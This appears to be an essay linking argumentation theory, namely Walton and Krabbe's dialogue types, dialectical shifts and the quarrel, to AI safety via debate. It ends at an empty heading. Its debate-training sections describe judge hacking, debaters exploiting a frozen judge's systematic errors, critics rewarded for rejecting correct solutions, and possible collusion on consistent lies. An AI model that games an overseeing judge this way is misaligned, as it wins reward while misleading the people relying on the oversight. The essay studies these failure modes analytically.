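# How training AI debaters to win can turn truth-seeking argument into quarrel

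## Types of dialogue and the debate game used to train AI

In AI safety research, debate is a method of training language models. Two models argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides which made the better case, and the training procedure rewards the winner. The method's designers hope that a judge who could not assess the answer alone will be able to do so after watching two strong opponents attack and defend it.

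Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another, is much older than research on AI debate and has mostly been about humans. Argumentation theorists hold that people argue for different purposes, under different rules, and that a conversation can start with one purpose and end with another. For example, a parliamentary exchange about a sales tax can turn into a row over who lied in the last election. Both fields are needed to determine whether models trained to win also drift from testing an answer to beating an opponent.

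### Six types of dialogue

*Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, sorts conversations into six basic types. Each type has a starting situation, an aim for each participant, and a goal for the conversation as a whole. The table below follows the book's table, which Walton and Macagno reprinted in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (2007).

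| Dialogue type | Starting situation | Participants' aim | Goal of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other side | Resolve the conflict by verbal means |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests, with a need to cooperate | Get the best for oneself | Make a deal |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Find a proof or destroy one | Growth of knowledge and agreement |
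| Deliberation | Need for action | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
| Eristic | Conflict and antagonism | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | Reach a provisional accommodation in the relationship |

Much of the theory depends on the difference between the last two columns. A negotiator wants good terms for himself, while the negotiation exists to produce a deal, and Walton and Macagno rank the private aim below the shared goal. Negotiators can still be selfish, because two people who each haggle hard can reach a bargain that suits both, as long as neither makes a bargain impossible.

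Inquiry is cooperative. Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, give the example of an air crash investigation, where nobody has taken a side yet and everyone wants to know what happened. An inquiry succeeds if it proves or disproves the proposition, or shows that the evidence cannot settle it. Persuasion dialogue starts from a disagreement and is openly adversarial. To win, a party must prove its thesis using only premises that the other party accepts, as Walton explains in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

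Greenwood and colleagues arrange these descriptions in a grid according to what two speakers believe about a proposition p. If one believes p and the other believes its negation, they can use persuasion to resolve the disagreement. If only one has a view, the other can seek information. If neither has a view, they can hold an inquiry. In eristic dialogue, of which the quarrel is the standard case, each side aims to defeat the other whatever the merits of the arguments. Greenwood and colleagues leave it out of the grid because they regard it as beyond rational discourse.

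Walton's later survey adds a seventh type of dialogue to the list, discovery, in which people look for a hypothesis worth testing. In the table in Macagno's *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (2008), the goal of eristic dialogue is to reveal the deeper basis of a conflict.

Debate in the everyday sense is missing from the table because Walton and Krabbe treat it as a mixed type, a persuasion dialogue with an eristic, or quarrelsome, element, held in front of a third party. Walton (1993) says in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that each debater's real goal is to win over an audience or referee, with arguments that "can be persuasive without necessarily being very rational". He thinks a good debate comes close to a persuasion dialogue, but many debates do not. The format that AI researchers borrowed was therefore already partly quarrelsome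 when only humans used it.

### Commitment, concession and retraction

Judging whether a speaker argues fairly requires a record of what that speaker has said. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed giving each participant in a formal dialogue a commitment store, the set of propositions that the participant has gone on record as accepting. Walton infers commitments from what a person says and does in the conversation, regardless of what the person believes. The concept is therefore useful for language models, since a reader can find a model's commitments in a transcript without first settling what, if anything, the model believes.

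*The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates the main moves with short conversations about skating. Peter says, "The fine skating weather is holding." Olga asks, "Why?" Because Peter is committed to the claim, he owes her a reason.

A speaker makes a concession by granting the other side a point. Suppose Peter asks, "Would you agree that the almanac is right?" and Olga answers, "Yes." He may then use the almanac's accuracy as a premise against her, but he may not demand that she prove the almanac reliable, because she granted the point without asserting it.

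A retraction withdraws a commitment. Olga asks, "Why?" about the skating weather, and this time Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." That ends the dispute, and Krabbe counts the dialogue as successful, though not very informative. On his account, every successful persuasion dialogue contains at least one retraction, because either the proponent gives up the thesis or the opponent gives up the doubt. A person who never retracts anything, even when faced with cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable discussant.

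Letting speakers retract at will is just as destructive. If Olga admits that a witness is trustworthy, lets Peter build his case on the admission and then questions whether the witness is trustworthy, Peter can never finish an argument. Krabbe would allow retraction but attach a small penalty, so that a speaker who withdraws a premise also loses the argument that depended on it. He expects the rules to be stricter in an inquiry than in a deliberation.

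Concessions are common in adversarial talk, too. In an example that Walton adapts from the logician Henry Prakken, Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but denies that this makes the car safe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul doesn't dispute that newspapers reported this, but he questions whether they are reliable on technical matters. Neither is trying to help the other, but each reply narrows the disagreement.

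### Debate as a way of training models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a problem of supervision. People can train a model by showing it how to do a task or, if they can't do the task themselves, by judging its attempts. But some answers are too hard to judge because they contain a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may itself be mistaken. Someone then has to point out that mistake, and so on, so the full exchange of criticisms is a debate.

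In their version, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on vacation, one debater might answer Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had not thought about passports now knows that the choice depends on whether one can arrive in time.

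A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. Even so, the game differs sharply from Krabbe's persuasion dialogue, where giving up a thesis resolves the dispute instead of forfeiting a reward.

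The case for having an opponent can be put mathematically. Let H be the verdict of a judge who can carry out only quick checks. A judge working alone on a question q computes H(q). A judge who checks an argument x supplied by one model can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument passes the check. If an opponent replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument passes whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, but it shows that the opponent's role is to search for a reply that defeats the argument. If the opponent searches poorly, a bad argument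 can pass because the reply that would defeat it was never found.

With actual judges, the success of the game depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper reports a test of the game on images of handwritten digits. Two players, choosing their moves by computer search, saw the whole digit. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name the false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar did not. In Krabbe's vocabulary, naming the digit was a commitment that the liar could not retract, and it accounted for about half of the gain over random pixels.

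Researchers can also have finished models argue and use the transcript to decide what to believe, but the 2018 proposal is about training. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the model can simply give its answer without a debate. The important result of training is the habits the model formed over thousands of earlier debates.

### One round, step by step

A leaner form of the game gives the two debaters different jobs: a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this form at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward.)

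The proposer receives a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic sees the problem and the written solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a critique. The judge, a smaller language model, reads all three texts and votes on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues take the vote eight times. If a fraction r of the votes favours the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always sum to one, so each side can gain only at the other's expense. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game, and it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The correct answer to the problem does not affect the rewards, and the researchers use it only to measure how training is going. The training algorithm then updates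 the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and the next round begins with slightly different debaters.

Irving and colleagues stressed that no debater in their 2018 game is forced to lie, because each picks the answer it defends and both may pick the same one. That feature is lost when a critic's reward is 1 − r, because the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is right.

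Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of attempt, reward and update many times. Each update shifts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, but the reward doesn't identify what was good about them. If critiques written in a confident tone get more votes, the model will use that tone more often, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth. "Training pressure" here means this push toward whatever wins.

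In self-play, the model trains against itself. Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for both roles, with different prompts, and train it on the results of both. Irving, talking to Quanta Magazine, compared debate to the self-play that has helped AI systems improve at games. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the model, so the critic has to find subtler faults as the proposer's solutions get better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that self-play has to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and that both players have to be trying to help the user in that state. The rules of Go count the score without error, but judges make mistakes when they score debates.

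### A judge that stands still

The judge in these experiments is usually frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the debaters' weights change. It is often also weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues chose a judge that solved about two thirds of the problems on its own; the debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This imitates a situation AI developers expect to face, in which people or older models must supervise a newer and more capable one. Irving and colleagues also fixed their judge, arguing that training it alongside the debaters would require already knowing the truth that the debate is supposed to uncover.

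The drawback is that the judge's errors persist throughout training, which gives the debaters time to find them. Random errors do little harm, since they favour each side about equally. But debaters can exploit systematic errors to win without being right, which is called judge hacking. The digit experiment shows this on a small scale. When the judge was shown random pixels, its mistakes were scattered fairly evenly, while the lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because the judge was easily led to mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9.

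In judge hacking, the debaters' reward rises while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Kenton and colleagues track it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance. Computing it requires an answer key. Debate is meant for questions without one, where a rising reward looks the same whether the debaters are learning the subject or learning to exploit the judge. An opponent can help by exposing the trick, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a short account also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that adding one reduced the hacking in their runs. But the opponent is under the same training pressure and faces the same judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists judge exploitation as an open challenge.

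Irving and colleagues saw the difficulty from the start, and headed one part of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that a training procedure could apply in advance. Without one, the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. The method relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other, so developers cannot simply remove the contest.

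Compared with the dialogue types in the table, the debate game is odd because its developers and its debaters have different goals. The developers want the result of an inquiry, which either establishes a proposition or shows that it is unsettled. The debaters take part in something closer to a persuasion dialogue before a third party, the setting in which Walton found arguments that persuade without being very rational. Human debaters can want to win and also care whether the audience ends up believing something true, but the reward in this game depends only on the verdict. The open question is when rewarding debaters for winning leads to better arguments and when it leads to a quarrel.

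## How a dialogue shifts from one type to another, and when the shift is legitimate

A conversation that starts as one type of dialogue can turn into another, a change that Walton and Krabbe call a dialectical shift. Two colleagues discussing a plan may pause to look up a figure that helps them judge it, or they may end up insulting each other, which stops the discussion. Walton and Krabbe call a shift licit if it serves the original dialogue or at least leaves room for it, and illicit if it gets in the way.

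### Sudden, gradual and concealed shifts

Some shifts are abrupt. Walton and Macagno describe negotiators who finish their talks, meet in a bar and start arguing about soccer, which has nothing to do with the negotiation. Other shifts are gradual, and the new dialogue grows out of the old one, as when people deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor begin asking experts whether reactors are safe.

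Shifts can also be open or concealed. In an open shift, both parties can see that the type of dialogue has changed. In a concealed shift, one party drops the agreed type of dialogue but carries on as if nothing had changed. Macagno gives the example of a news report that supports one side of a controversy and leaves out the other, so a reader who expects information gets one half of a persuasion dialogue. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, quote Walton's explanation that concealed shifts work because a move that would be correct in the new dialogue can look correct to a listener who has not noticed the change.

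A conversation can change without shifting to another type of dialogue. A persuasion dialogue can take on what Walton and Krabbe call the flavour of another type, for example when one party starts to talk like an expert instructing a layman. The parties may change the subject and go on arguing in the same way. They may also tighten the rules. Walton describes loose discussions in which people begin to insist on exact definitions and explicit premises, which makes it harder to take back a commitment. The mood may get colder, but the type of dialogue stays the same. Likewise, in AI debate, a critic that demands a justification for every step may look hostile while doing what the developers want.

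### Embedding

Walton and Krabbe call a second dialogue embedded when it serves the original one. In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, Walton gives the example of a legislature debating whether to install a dam. Before voting, the members consult engineers and ecologists, and perhaps the accountants who worked out the cost. They shift from deliberation to information-seeking, then return to deliberation knowing more about the dam.

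Embedding can also help a dialogue that has got stuck. In an example that Walton and Macagno discuss, a homeowner has signed a fixed-price building contract that doesn't specify the depth of the foundations. The contractor suggests two feet, but the owner thinks five is closer to normal. The contractor replies that he gave way over steel girders for the roof, so the owner should now give way over the foundations. A sensible owner would refuse this trade and ask whether the government has standards for that kind of soil, how deep the neighbours' foundations go and how great the earthquake risk is. They can resume negotiating once they have the answers. Bargaining alone could have produced a deal on foundations that were too shallow, because the depth a house needs doesn't depend on who made the last concession.

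The return from an embedded dialogue can go wrong. Macagno retells the case of Mrs Francois, a 63-year-old patient with peritonitis who refused an operation she needed to survive. Her doctors were deliberating about treatment and had consulted a surgeon, which was a useful embedding. Her family then said they would blame the surgeon for her death if he did not operate. Macagno argues that this threat turned the deliberation into a negotiation. The family had made the decision about the surgeon's interests instead of what to do for a patient who had refused consent.

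### Walton's test

Walton set out a procedure for judging shifts in a 1992 paper, which Žagar (2018), in *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?*, quotes at length. It has four steps:

1. Identify the dialogue that the parties originally meant to have.
2. Identify the dialogue they are having now.
3. Looking back, ask whether the new dialogue supports the goals of the original, at least allows the parties to pursue them, or blocks them.
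4. Ask whether both parties agreed to the change, or whether one of them made it alone or forced it on the other.

Walton leaves open how the last two steps combine. In *About Old and New Dialectic*, Krabbe and van Laar (2007) offer a strict reading of his later work. On this reading, harmless interruptions are legitimate, but any other shift is legitimate only if the new dialogue helps achieve the goals of the old one, the speaker has made the change clear, and the respondent agrees to it, explicitly or implicitly.

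One of Walton's own examples casts doubt on whether a legitimate shift requires agreement. Karen and Doug are having a critical discussion while cycling near Sassenheim, and Karen turns the talk to what they should do. Walton counts her shift as legitimate, although van Eemeren and Houtlosser point out that she seems to make it alone. Either agreement is not necessary, or Doug agrees by going along with her. But if silence counts as agreement, a concealed shift could meet the requirement simply because nobody noticed it.

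Walton reports that the computer scientists Simon Wells and Chris Reed built formal rules for moving from persuasion to negotiation. A party who wants to shift has to request it, and the other party can accept the request or continue the current dialogue. Under rules like these, a reader can check a transcript for the request and the reply instead of guessing what the parties silently accepted.

In AI debate, agreement between the two debaters matters less than it does in Walton's examples, because the debate is for the judge and the developers. If two models start trading insults, an observer might say they have agreed to quarrel, but the judge and the developers have not. Whether the shift is legitimate therefore depends mostly on how it affects the debate's original goal.

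### The test applied to three cases

The first two cases come from Norman, Carbogim and colleagues (2003), in *Argument and Multi-Agent Systems*, and Macagno uses both to illustrate shifts.

Two agents want to hang a picture. One has the picture and a hammer, and knows that the other can get a nail. It proposes to hang the picture if the other will supply the nail. They began by deliberating about how to carry out a shared plan, and they are now negotiating over a nail. The negotiation serves the deliberation because the plan requires the nail. The proposal is open, so the second agent can accept it, refuse it or ask for something else. If the second agent accepts, the shift passes every step of the test.

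An airline's new chief executive cut costs, which angered the union, and it began to portray him as a devil. Talks between the union and management broke down, and the company went bankrupt. The dialogue began as a negotiation, but Macagno classes what it became as a quarrel, because attacking the executive's character did nothing to resolve the conflict of interests. The shift was illicit because the attacks blocked the deal and nothing in the case suggests that management agreed to the change.

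That verdict rests on two sentences of facts, which do not show that the insults caused the breakdown. The union might have rejected the cost cuts even if everyone had been polite. It also matters what the union wanted. Walton and Macagno consider most shifts from negotiation to quarrel merely useless, because nobody gains from them, but they make an exception for a party whose real purpose was to prevent a deal. That party is using the quarrel as a strategy and will not stop when told that it obstructs the negotiation.

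The third case is the parliamentary row over a sales tax, which Walton quotes from the official record. On 19 December 1989, during Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons, the opposition leader John Turner attacked the goods and services tax that the finance minister, Michael Wilson, was preparing. Turner listed seven promises he said Wilson had made during the election campaign, including that the tax would not be inflationary and would be easy to administer. He then asked why Wilson did not apply the tax to all the lies the Conservatives had told in the campaign, since that would erase the deficit overnight. The prime minister, Brian Mulroney, objected that this was not a question and called it a farce. Wilson said he had heard "a lot of needless abuse" and that if they were going to debate the tax, they should do so.

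Walton judges that Turner turned a debate about the tax into a quarrel. The change was one-sided, because Wilson refused it in his reply and asked to return to the debate. Walton concludes that Turner's argument contributed nothing to the debate, and that ministers were right to call it abuse.

This seems too harsh on the first half of the speech. Whether a tax will cause inflation bears on whether to adopt it, and if a minister has promised that it won't, an opponent may fairly hold him to that. The shift comes with the line about lies, which no answer about the tax could have adequately addressed. By dismissing the whole speech as abuse, Wilson also avoided answering for the seven promises. Accusing an opponent of quarrelling can therefore be a way to dodge an argument, and a judge who penalises every speech containing an insult may dismiss good points along with the insult.

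### How a discussion descends into a quarrel

Turner went straight from debate to insult. Walton also describes cascading, in which one shift follows another. His diagram starts with critical discussion, a persuasion dialogue in which the parties test each other's arguments to resolve a difference of opinion. The dialogue then shifts to negotiation and finally to quarrel.

He gives no example with all three stages, but a case from his book with Krabbe shows how the first step can happen. A union leader arguing for a pay raise says that the workers may get angry and strike, with disastrous consequences for all. The president of the board replies that he would gladly grant the raise, but his colleagues would sooner close the shop. Neither remark bears on whether the workers deserve more money. The union leader's threat has turned an argument about the merits into bargaining, and the president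 has accepted the change by making a threat of his own. Both sides have stopped giving reasons for their positions and started trying to hurt each other's interests. If the bargaining fails, they could easily move on to personal attacks.

Walton thinks that personal attacks often trigger the shift to a quarrel because the target is tempted to reply in kind, which logicians call *tu quoque*, "you too". In one of his examples, a reporter has criticised politicians for accepting big speaking fees and free trips to Honolulu. A politician answers that the reporter, in her work as a political and travel writer, has often accepted the same benefits, and calls her a hypocrite. They are no longer discussing whether politicians should take the trips. If the reporter returns to that question, she leaves the charge of hypocrisy unanswered, and if she answers the charge, she is arguing about herself.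 Attacking the politician in return can therefore seem like the only way to avoid being put at a disadvantage.

Walton does not treat every such reply as a fallacy. The reporter's conduct seems to conflict with the principle she stated, and a critic may reasonably ask her to explain the conflict. Walton considers personal attacks especially dangerous, even when they have some basis, because of the exchange they tend to set off.

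Aristotle noticed that one participant's bad conduct can make the other argue badly too. Krabbe and van Laar discuss his portrait of the peevish answerer, who refuses to accept a general statement no matter how many instances of it he has granted, yet offers no objection. Aristotle says that with such a person, it is sometimes necessary to attack the speaker rather than the thesis. This advice helps explain why a cascade is hard to stop. Each party can defend its latest attack as a response to the other's misconduct, and both may be right from inside the exchange.

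### How the same argument can be sound or fallacious

Walton judges individual arguments by the same standard as shifts. An argument is relevant if it helps move the dialogue toward its goal. Because different types of dialogue have different goals, an argument can be normal practice in one type and a fallacy in another.

Threats are the simplest case. In talks between a union and management, each side may warn what it will do if the other refuses its terms, and Walton accepts this, within limits, as ordinary negotiation. He contrasts it with a philosophy seminar on free will in which the professor tells a student to stop advocating an argument or get a failing grade. The student may be wise to obey, but the threat is not evidence about free will.

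The burden of proof can matter as much as the type of dialogue. Macagno takes from Walton the case of a customer who says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's but has lost the receipt. The cleaner's books contain no record of the dress, and the judge rules for the cleaner because the customer has not proved her claim. She could have argued that she must have left the dress there because the cleaner could not prove he never received it. Both arguments draw a conclusion from a lack of proof, but only the one for the cleaner is reasonable, because the court's rules require the customer to prove delivery.

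Walton examines a concealed shift in detail using a textbook example about the Mexican War. The argument is that the United States had justice on its side in 1848, because to question this is unpatriotic and would give comfort to the country's enemies. He separates two possible conclusions:

- A: The United States had justice on its side.
- A+: One should not publicly question whether the United States had justice on its side.

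The premises give some support to A+ but none to A. The argument would be relevant, and might even be good, if people were deliberating in wartime about what to say in public, but it is irrelevant in a history class discussing who was in the right. It persuades because A and A+ sound so alike that a listener may take support for one as support for the other.

An AI debater could exploit the same confusion. Suppose the judge must decide whether a solution's final answer is correct, and the critic argues that relying on such a sketchy solution would be reckless. That may be good advice, but a sketchy solution can still have the right answer. A judge who votes against it for this reason has decided whether to rely on the solution instead of whether its answer is correct.

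### The pragma-dialectical objection

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser belong to a rival school, pragma-dialectics. This school also uses the term "critical discussion", but for an ideal model against which it measures all argumentative exchanges, rather than for one type of dialogue among several. The model's rules set out how two parties would resolve a difference of opinion on the merits, and any breach of the rules is a fallacy.

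They agree with Walton that nobody can judge a move without its context, but object that he and Krabbe use "dialogue type" both for a norm and for a description of what people do. Walton and Krabbe present the types as normative models and warn readers not to confuse them with accounts of real behaviour. But they also say everyday discussions can be mixtures of these models, and Walton supports the idea of a shift with fieldwork by the anthropologists Blom and Gumperz, who found that students could tell from a change in how people spoke that an academic discussion had become a personal chat. Such fieldwork can show that people recognise different kinds of conversation, but not how anyone ought to argue in them.

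Walton says that each participant in a quarrel aims to hit out at the other and, if possible, humiliate them. This is plausible as a description, but if it were a norm, the speaker who humiliated the other more would be quarrelling better. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser ask what could justify such a standard.

They also doubt that the concept of a shift adds anything. A critic can say that a threat is out of place in a persuasion dialogue without adding that the speaker has moved to a negotiation. The concept may even give offenders an excuse, because someone accused of a fallacy could reply that the move was a proposal to start a new dialogue and was never part of the old one.

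Van Eemeren and Houtlosser instead separate the norm for argument from descriptions of how people argue. The norm is the critical discussion, whose rules hold everywhere. The descriptions cover "activity types", which are established practices that researchers can observe, such as a court case or a political debate. Participants usually want both to be reasonable and to win. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call trying to do both at once strategic manoeuvring, and they regard it as legitimate. It derails when the wish to persuade overrides the commitment to a critical exchange and the speaker breaks a rule. The criteria for deciding whether a rule has been broken can vary with the activity type. For example, a lawyer can properly appeal to authority by citing a legal code, but an appeal to authority in a political debate has to meet other criteria.

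### Replies to the objection

Krabbe and van Laar answer an earlier version of the objection by accepting the distinction. They propose to treat Walton's dialogue types as activity types and to develop a separate normative model for each. For example, a model of negotiation would specify how two people ought to bargain if they want to reach a deal, regardless of what negotiators usually do. They admit that much of this work remains undone. The pragma-dialecticians themselves supplied a detailed model of persuasion dialogue, but the models for the other types are less clear.

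They also drop Walton's requirement that a shift always be judged by the standards of the original dialogue. They think the evaluator may choose the model of dialogue that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so the same shift can be illegitimate by the norms of negotiation and legitimate by those of persuasion. Evaluators then don't have to find out how every conversation began, but the verdict depends on who is judging. This is a small problem in AI debate, because the developers have said what the debate is for and an evaluator has good reason to use their goal.

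Walton's later account makes the types more clearly normative. He calls them technical artifacts that need not match any real conversation exactly, and points to formal systems that spell out their rules. One of these, by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, divides deliberation into eight stages, from opening a question about what to do through proposing and revising options to confirming a choice. Such systems remove much of the vagueness where they exist. They don't justify the quarrel as a norm, but the test doesn't require that, because it measures a quarrel against the goals of the dialogue it interrupted.

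Dialogue shifts help explain why people fall for fallacies, so the charge that shifts add nothing is weaker than it looks. Calling the Mexican War argument irrelevant identifies its fault but doesn't explain why anyone would fall for it. The shift does, because the argument would be reasonable in a deliberation. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser offer a compatible explanation, that fallacies often stretch a legitimate way of arguing too far while listeners go on assuming that the speaker is reasonable. Under Wells and Reed's rules, a speaker who wants a new dialogue has to ask for one, so speakers can't excuse a fallacy by saying it was really a proposal to change the dialogue.

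The Amsterdam view better handles the question of how far norms can vary. Walton and Macagno concede that dialogue types cannot by themselves settle which shifts are legitimate, and that the analyst must also consider the institution, the relationship between the speakers and what they take for granted. They also say that during the French Revolution it was perfectly reasonable to argue that an accused person who could not prove innocence was guilty. A revolutionary court may well have accepted that argument, but this does not make it a good way to find out who committed a crime. A critic can say so by using a standard independent of the institution. Developers of AI debate need such a standard too, because a judge with a systematic bias may routinely accept bad arguments.

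Other critics think a single ideal is too demanding for debate. *The Rhetorical Audience In Public Debate And The Strategies Of Vote-Gathering* (1998) groups Walton with the pragma-dialecticians and objects to both. It argues that political debate has its own norms because debaters are trying to win over a third party instead of cooperating to resolve a dispute. On this view, it is a mistake to judge Turner as if he were trying to persuade Wilson. This describes parliament fairly, and it fits AI debaters too. But even if it is normal in politics, a move that wins the judge over while hiding the truth defeats the developers' purpose.

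The two main accounts often condemn the same moves for different reasons. Walton would say that the professor who threatened to fail the student left the discussion of free will for a dialogue in which threats are allowed. For van Eemeren and Houtlosser, the professor was still in the discussion, but his manoeuvring derailed because he broke the rule against preventing the other party from advancing a viewpoint. Turner's line about lies is an illicit shift to a quarrel on Walton's account and a derailment within a parliamentary debate on theirs. The two accounts are more likely to disagree about a threat to strike during wage talks. Walton can accept it as a normal part of negotiation, while van Eemeren and Houtlosser would still have to ask whether it breaks the rules of critical discussion, using criteria suited to wage talks.

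The difference affects how to read a transcript of AI debaters. Suppose a critic invents an error in a correct proof. A pragma-dialectician can ask whether that single critique breaks a rule. Walton would want to see more of the exchange. If the critic drops the charge once the proposer has answered it, it has made a bad argument but has not left the persuasion dialogue. If it repeats the charge unchanged, or starts attacking the proposer's honesty, Walton has grounds for saying that the dialogue has shifted.

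## What separates a quarrel from hard argument

A critic that keeps repeating an objection after the proposer has answered it may be quarrelling, or it may have spotted a weakness in the answer. The critic's tone doesn't show which, because people can argue fiercely and still be fair.

### The quarrel and the eristic discussion

Walton, in *Informal Logic*, ranks the quarrel as the lowest level of argument. A quarrel has almost no rules, and speakers use any means, fair or not, to attack each other. They become emotional, lose their sense of proportion, and usually regret what they said afterwards.

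People in a quarrel also tolerate irrelevant and circular arguments. In an inquiry, a circular argument fails because the premises have to be better established than the conclusion. In a persuasion dialogue, it fails because it assumes what the other side doubts. But two people quarrelling about who ruined a holiday lose little by arguing in a circle, since neither is trying to prove anything. An accusation unrelated to the holiday may even work better if it hurts more.

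Walton says the quarrel is useful for letting people vent their feelings. Walton and Macagno add that those feelings might otherwise lead to frustration or a physical fight. Ideally, each party learns how the other feels and they get on better afterwards, but this doesn't help answer the question they were arguing about.

Walton and Krabbe identify a second, calmer kind of eristic dialogue, the eristic discussion, in which the parties compete to see who is cleverer at constructing persuasive and often tricky arguments. Krabbe and van Laar collect Aristotle's practical advice for such contests. A questioner can argue at great length, because people find it hard to keep many things in view at once. He can also speak fast so that his opponent falls behind, or make his opponent angry and therefore careless. The answerer should worry more about appearing to be refuted than about being refuted.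 None of these tricks requires the person using it to be angry.

### Opposition does not make a quarrel

Philosophers disagree about how much opposition belongs in argument. In *Who's afraid of adversariality?*, Dutilh Novaes describes two extreme positions, that argument should ideally never be adversarial and that it always is and should be. She argues that the right amount depends on the case. Persuasion dialogue is adversarial, but Walton gives each party a duty that people in a quarrel don't have. Besides proving their own thesis, they must answer the other side's questions helpfully and honestly, so that the other side can gather premises for its own case.

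Krabbe and van Laar offer a more exact distinction based on a speaker's strategy, which they define as a rule that picks a move in every situation the conversation might reach. A *permissible* strategy contains only moves that contribute to the shared goal of the dialogue. An *assertive* strategy contains moves that further the speaker's own aim, whether or not the rules allow them. An *appropriate* strategy serves both goals where it can and puts the shared goal first where they conflict. In hard argument, the speaker follows an appropriate strategy, pressing the case as far as the shared goal permits. A speaker with an assertive strategy may behave identically until fair play and winning require different moves.

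In hard argument, unlike in a quarrel, good reasons from the other side still bind the speaker. The difference often shows when one side raises a cogent objection, which a speaker who is arguing fairly either answers or gives something up to accommodate. Krabbe has a comic example in which one speaker asks another whether he ever answers a question. The second says he never does. Asked whether that is his answer, he confirms it, then has to admit that he has just answered a question. He retreats to "Well, sometimes." Someone bent on winning could have denied his earlier words or called the question childish.

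A debater can be persistent without being quarrelsome. Baumtrog's *The Willingness to be Rationally Persuaded* treats that willingness as a virtue between the vices of never sticking to a position and never giving one up. A critic that has found a real error should keep pointing it out, however many bad replies it gets.

Good humour does not show that an argument is fair, either. *Meeting in the House of Callias* (Krabbe, 2001) discusses Plato's account of Socrates questioning the sophist Protagoras before a house full of guests. Protagoras dislikes answering questions, and the guests applaud when he gives a short speech that does not address what Socrates asked. Socrates threatens to leave, and they negotiate until everyone agrees that the guests will chair the discussion and call Protagoras back if he strays from the question. By the end, Protagoras is sulking and answers with grunts and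 nods. But he argues better than he did in the speech, because he admits that no ignorant man can be courageous, although he had earlier insisted that many ignorant men are.

### Debate before a third party

Debate falls between persuasion dialogue and the quarrel. Walton places it a step above the quarrel because rules determine who speaks and for how long, and the person who decides the outcome is not the target of the attacks. But the rules may allow all kinds of fallacies, and people may praise an unfair move as good tactics. Since the aim is to win over the audience or referee, a debater's argument only needs to seem reasonable.

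How close a debate comes to a quarrel depends partly on the institution. Walton and Macagno note that university debates forbid some personal attacks that political debates allow. A referee who penalises evasion can also make a debater answer an objection that a quarreller would ignore. It is therefore too sweeping to regard debate as hostile by nature, a kind of public quarrel, as many people do according to Jørgensen's *Debate for Better or Worse*.

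The judge's competence also matters. Krabbe describes a company of discussants, people who accept a common procedure for arguing. Bystanders who belong to the company can hold the speakers to that procedure, as the guests did with Protagoras, though they had also applauded his evasion. When outsiders begin to influence the conversation, it shifts towards debate. In AI debate, a judge that can check each step of a proof is like a member of the company, while one that cannot follow the proof and goes by how confident each side sounds is more like an outsider.

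The judge's presence also changes when a speaker has to answer a good objection. In a persuasion dialogue, a party that ignores a good objection fails to persuade the person who raised it. A debater needs to persuade the judge, not its opponent, so ignoring the objection hurts its chances only if the judge notices. The same two debaters could therefore argue well before one judge and resort to scoring points before another.

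### From inquiry to persuasion, and from persuasion to quarrel

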